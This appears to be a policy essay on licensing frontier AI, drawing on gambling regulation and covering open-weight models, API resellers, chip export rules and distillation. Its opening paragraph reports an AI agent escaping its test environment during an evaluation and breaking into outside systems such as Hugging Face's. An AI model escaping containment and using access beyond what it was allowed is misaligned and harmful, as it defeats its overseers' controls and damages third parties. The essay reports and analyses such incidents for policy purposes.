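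A licence required only at release would not have prevented an incident in July 2026. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent running on two of the company's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the evaluation. Even the tests that the SAFE AI Act would require before internal use could cause a similar accident unless the testers contained the model better than OpenAI did.

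OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000, that METR used to investigate the break-in, Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A regulator that needs the suspect's help to afford an investigation is in a weak position, though this doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be quicker and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

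### Could developers choose a friendlier regulator?

Prediction markets avoided state betting rules by claiming that only a more permissive federal agency could regulate them. The equivalent risk for AI is that a weak federal law overrides stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged it the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but concluded that overriding the states would make it do more harm than good as written. The trade-off was sharper in a September Senate draft, which would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

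None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, which, at least on paper, removes the main way a company could switch regulators. AI developers are also less able than sportsbooks to play states off against each other, because the three state laws apply based on computing power or revenue, and few large developers could afford to refuse customers in California, New York and Illinois.

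Under the bills, a developer might still be able to pick which verification organisation examines it. The organisations would then compete for its business, and the strict ones might lose. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this with a yearly check on each verifier's independence, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. California's legislature passed a bill this year to certify verifiers by 2028. How well either would work depends on whether the government is willing to disqualify a verifier that never finds anything wrong. If a regulator assigned the verifiers itself, developers couldn't choose a lenient one.

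### Would governments come to depend on the industry?

Worries about a small amount of betting tax revenue helped weaken Colorado's gambling bill. With AI, governments are more likely to depend on the product itself. They want the best models for defence and intelligence, and to find weaknesses in their own software before an enemy does. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the federal government is a major customer of many of the developers it reviews. If an agency refuses a model, it may therefore be blocking one that the Pentagon wants.

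Fear of falling behind China adds to the pressure. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection to the 90-day draft of the executive order was that it would slow American developers in the race with China, and the president signed an order that allowed 30 days. One case can't show that a future regulator would also give way, and the same administration blocked two of Anthropic's models ten days later. But officials made both decisions without a public standard, so nobody can tell how much either depended on evidence about the models.

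Licensing also gives the government power over developers. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it tried to designate the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress argues that other developers will have noticed, and that a president could use approval of new models to punish critics. State gambling regulators rarely have comparable disputes with sportsbooks. Letting courts review each refusal would protect companies from such punishment, and publishing test results would help protect the public from a regulator that approves whatever a favoured company builds.

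Companies are also helping to write the rules. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Lawmakers need industry advice even more on AI than they did on sports betting, because few people outside the companies know how the newest models work. A licensing regulator therefore needs expert staff who don't hope to be hired by a developer about as much as it needs legal powers.

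## AI supply that a licence does not reach

Bettors can avoid licensed sportsbooks by using offshore sites, and AI users can avoid licensed developers in similar ways. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, or buy access to a closed model from a reseller who ignores the developer's rules. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which don't need an American licence to publish them.

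### How far open-weight models trail

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open-weight and closed models the same hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On one of AISI's simulated company networks, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

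Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the hacking lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of scores on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably fairer.

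This lag is roughly how long a licence could limit who has a new capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match those two between August and November. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether they will, and it treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

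Once a model's weights are published, a regulator can do very little. Prosecutors have targeted the websites and payment systems that offshore sportsbooks have to keep running, but a downloaded model needs neither. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because someone who has the weights can often undo it easily. The open-weight models that AISI tested rarely refused such requests anyway.

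A government could put duties on hosting companies, since the largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own and many users run them on rented machines. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Duties on hosts would give the government some more time, but only for the newest capabilities.

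### Resold access

On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. A reseller sells the use of its accounts with a developer, so the developer sees the reseller's account but not the person using it. Jontay Porter similarly got round sportsbooks' identity checks by betting through someone else's account.

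The NCSC's findings are good evidence that attackers use AI supply outside the developers' control, but it isn't clear how many used open models and how many bought resold access. The harm was also fairly ordinary. AI mostly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thinks basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warns that future tools may be quieter.

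A licence could do more about resellers than about open weights, because resellers depend on a company that would hold a licence. The regulator could require developers to check who their customers are and close accounts that show signs of resale. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that the leading American companies already look for misuse, with mixed success, and must balance preventing it against keeping their products easy to use. British gambling regulators face the same trade-off. Strict checks on closed models may also make open-weight ones more popular with attackers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell models stripped of their safeguards.

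### Chips and data centres

An illegal bookmaker needs almost nothing whose supply a government could cut off, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that satellites can photograph.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used such photographs to study one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much heat it could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Using this and figures on Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that the site runs about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these do the work of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common yardstick for AI computing. That is about 7% of the capacity of the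 world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

China is shorter on chips than on data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because American export controls hold back its manufacturing.

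Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that this remote access would equal 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds the combined computing power of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March, about 690,000 H100s.

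A US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the rule, says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Sellers anywhere in the world now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule treats a subsidiary abroad the same way if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

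The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or less than 1% of Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing work among them. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there, because BIS fears that other companies would pass the chips on.

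Licensing chip exports gives the government some control over developers who would never apply for a licence to train a model. But that control depends on sellers knowing their customers and on the policy of the government of the day. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to export some strong chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The November rule also abolished an export control on the weights of some advanced closed models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced that control, but the government never enforced it.

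Chip controls also work mainly on training, so they can delay new models but do nothing about copies of existing ones. A shortage of chips does not necessarily mean weak models, either. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, but their best open-weight models trail by only months.

### The dispute over distillation

American officials think much of the explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it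 disguised its requests. The agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

Developers do distil models, and the dispute is over how much they do it, whether they disguise it and whether they break the terms that American companies set for their customers. Even a Just Security article calling for government action describes the technique as well established and often legitimate. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Reuters concluded that this could undercut the chip controls. One unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation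 as the main reason for the narrower gap between American and Chinese AI, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The evidence doesn't settle which of them is right. Chinese companies also employ strong researchers and rent foreign chips, and outsiders can't tell how good their models would have been without American models' answers to learn from. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice. If he is right, the lag should start to grow.

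Any closed model that a regulator approves for sale can be used to train an unlicensed one through distillation, so approval lets some of the model's abilities spread beyond paying customers. Better checks on customers would slow both distillation and resale. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also threatened to sanction companies that distil models covertly and to put them on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

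### When one user is enough

How much this unlicensed supply matters depends on the kind of harm. Gambling harm grows roughly with the number of gamblers. If licensing leads 760 of 1,000 offshore gamblers to switch to licensed operators, harm from offshore betting falls by about 76%, provided those who switch were betting as heavily as those who stay. The American evidence doesn't suggest a fall nearly that large, but a smaller one would still be worthwhile.

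Some AI risks don't add up in this way, because one success would be a catastrophe. Let n be the number of people with unlicensed access to a dangerous capability, and p the chance that any one of them causes the catastrophe. Each person fails to cause it with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

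1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per person (p) | 1,000 people | 240 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | nearly 100% | 91% | 9.6% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Cutting access by 76% barely helps in the first row. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance, about ten are expected to succeed. With 240 people, the expected number is still between two and three, so a catastrophe remains very likely. The government would have to cut the number of people to ten to bring the risk below 10%. In the second row, the same 76% cut removes about three-quarters of the risk, almost exactly as with gambling. Each person removed reduces the risk nearly in proportion when the product of n and p is well below 1, but removing most people achieves little when it is well above 1.

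If 0.01% is the chance per year, then 240 people over ten years bring the total risk to 21%, so a restriction that looks adequate at first may not be enough if it is never tightened. The risk also depends on which people remain. If only ten of the 1,000 intend to cause harm, and each has a 10% chance of success, the total risk is 65%. A licence that draws away 760 of the harmless users leaves it at 65%, and harmless users are probably the most willing to accept a licence.

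Most misuse of AI today resembles gambling in this respect. Fraud, fake nude images and the attacks that the NCSC described each hurt a limited number of people, and the total harm comes from many such acts. Imperfect controls on resellers and open models are worthwhile against these harms because each attacker who gives up reduces the total. Help with a biological weapon is the clearest example of the other kind of harm, since a single outbreak could kill a great many people. A cyberattack could be either kind, depending on how much it disables and for how long. No one has measured p for any of the catastrophic cases, so we don't know which row of the table is closer to the truth.

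The formula gives a more encouraging result for the danger that a developer loses control of its own system, because n is then the number of developers able to build such a system, not the number of people who can download one. If five developers each ran a 1% risk, the total risk would be 4.9%, and a sixth, unlicensed developer would raise it to 5.9%. A licence that actually lowered the risk at five of the six would remove most of the danger, and chip controls could keep the number of developers small.

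### Should governments restrict open weights?

The case for restricting open weights is that nobody can recall them after publication. For a capability in the first row of the table, the number of people with access matters a great deal, and publishing weights extends access from vetted customers to anyone with the hardware. A licence that covered only closed models would control a dangerous capability only until someone published an open model that matched it.

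Critics of restricting open-weight models point first to the benefits that would be lost. Organisations can run these models privately without sending their data to another company, adapt them to particular jobs, and be sure that a supplier will not change them. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to weights. Open models are also cheap. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Low prices help attackers, but they help far more businesses and limit what the few closed developers can charge.

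Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agent, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, who thinks his argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

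Papadatos has the stronger argument for now. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. But defenders can partly close this gap by sending out updates faster, and following the NCSC's advice on basic security would lower p for every attacker, including those with an open model that no government can recall.

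The more serious objection is that one country's restriction may change little. If the United States had barred its own companies from publishing weights this year, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking at its release. The Trump administration has considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List because of risks from open models, and Axios reports that this would effectively cut off American access without a licence. A listing would stop law-abiding American companies but do little to stop criminals, who can keep the copies they already have. The White House also wants to preserve open development, and its voluntary tests of new models reportedly leave open ones out.

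A rule on release could be much narrower than a ban on open weights. It could require a developer to show through testing, before publication, that its model lacks specific dangerous abilities, or to hold back the weights for some months while defenders use closed models to find and fix weaknesses. AISI thinks that combining several measures, from changes in training to outside audits, could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. The tests for dangerous abilities would leave most open models unaffected. They would help most with abilities that could let a single user cause a catastrophe, but only if China applied them too, because its companies publish the strongest open models.
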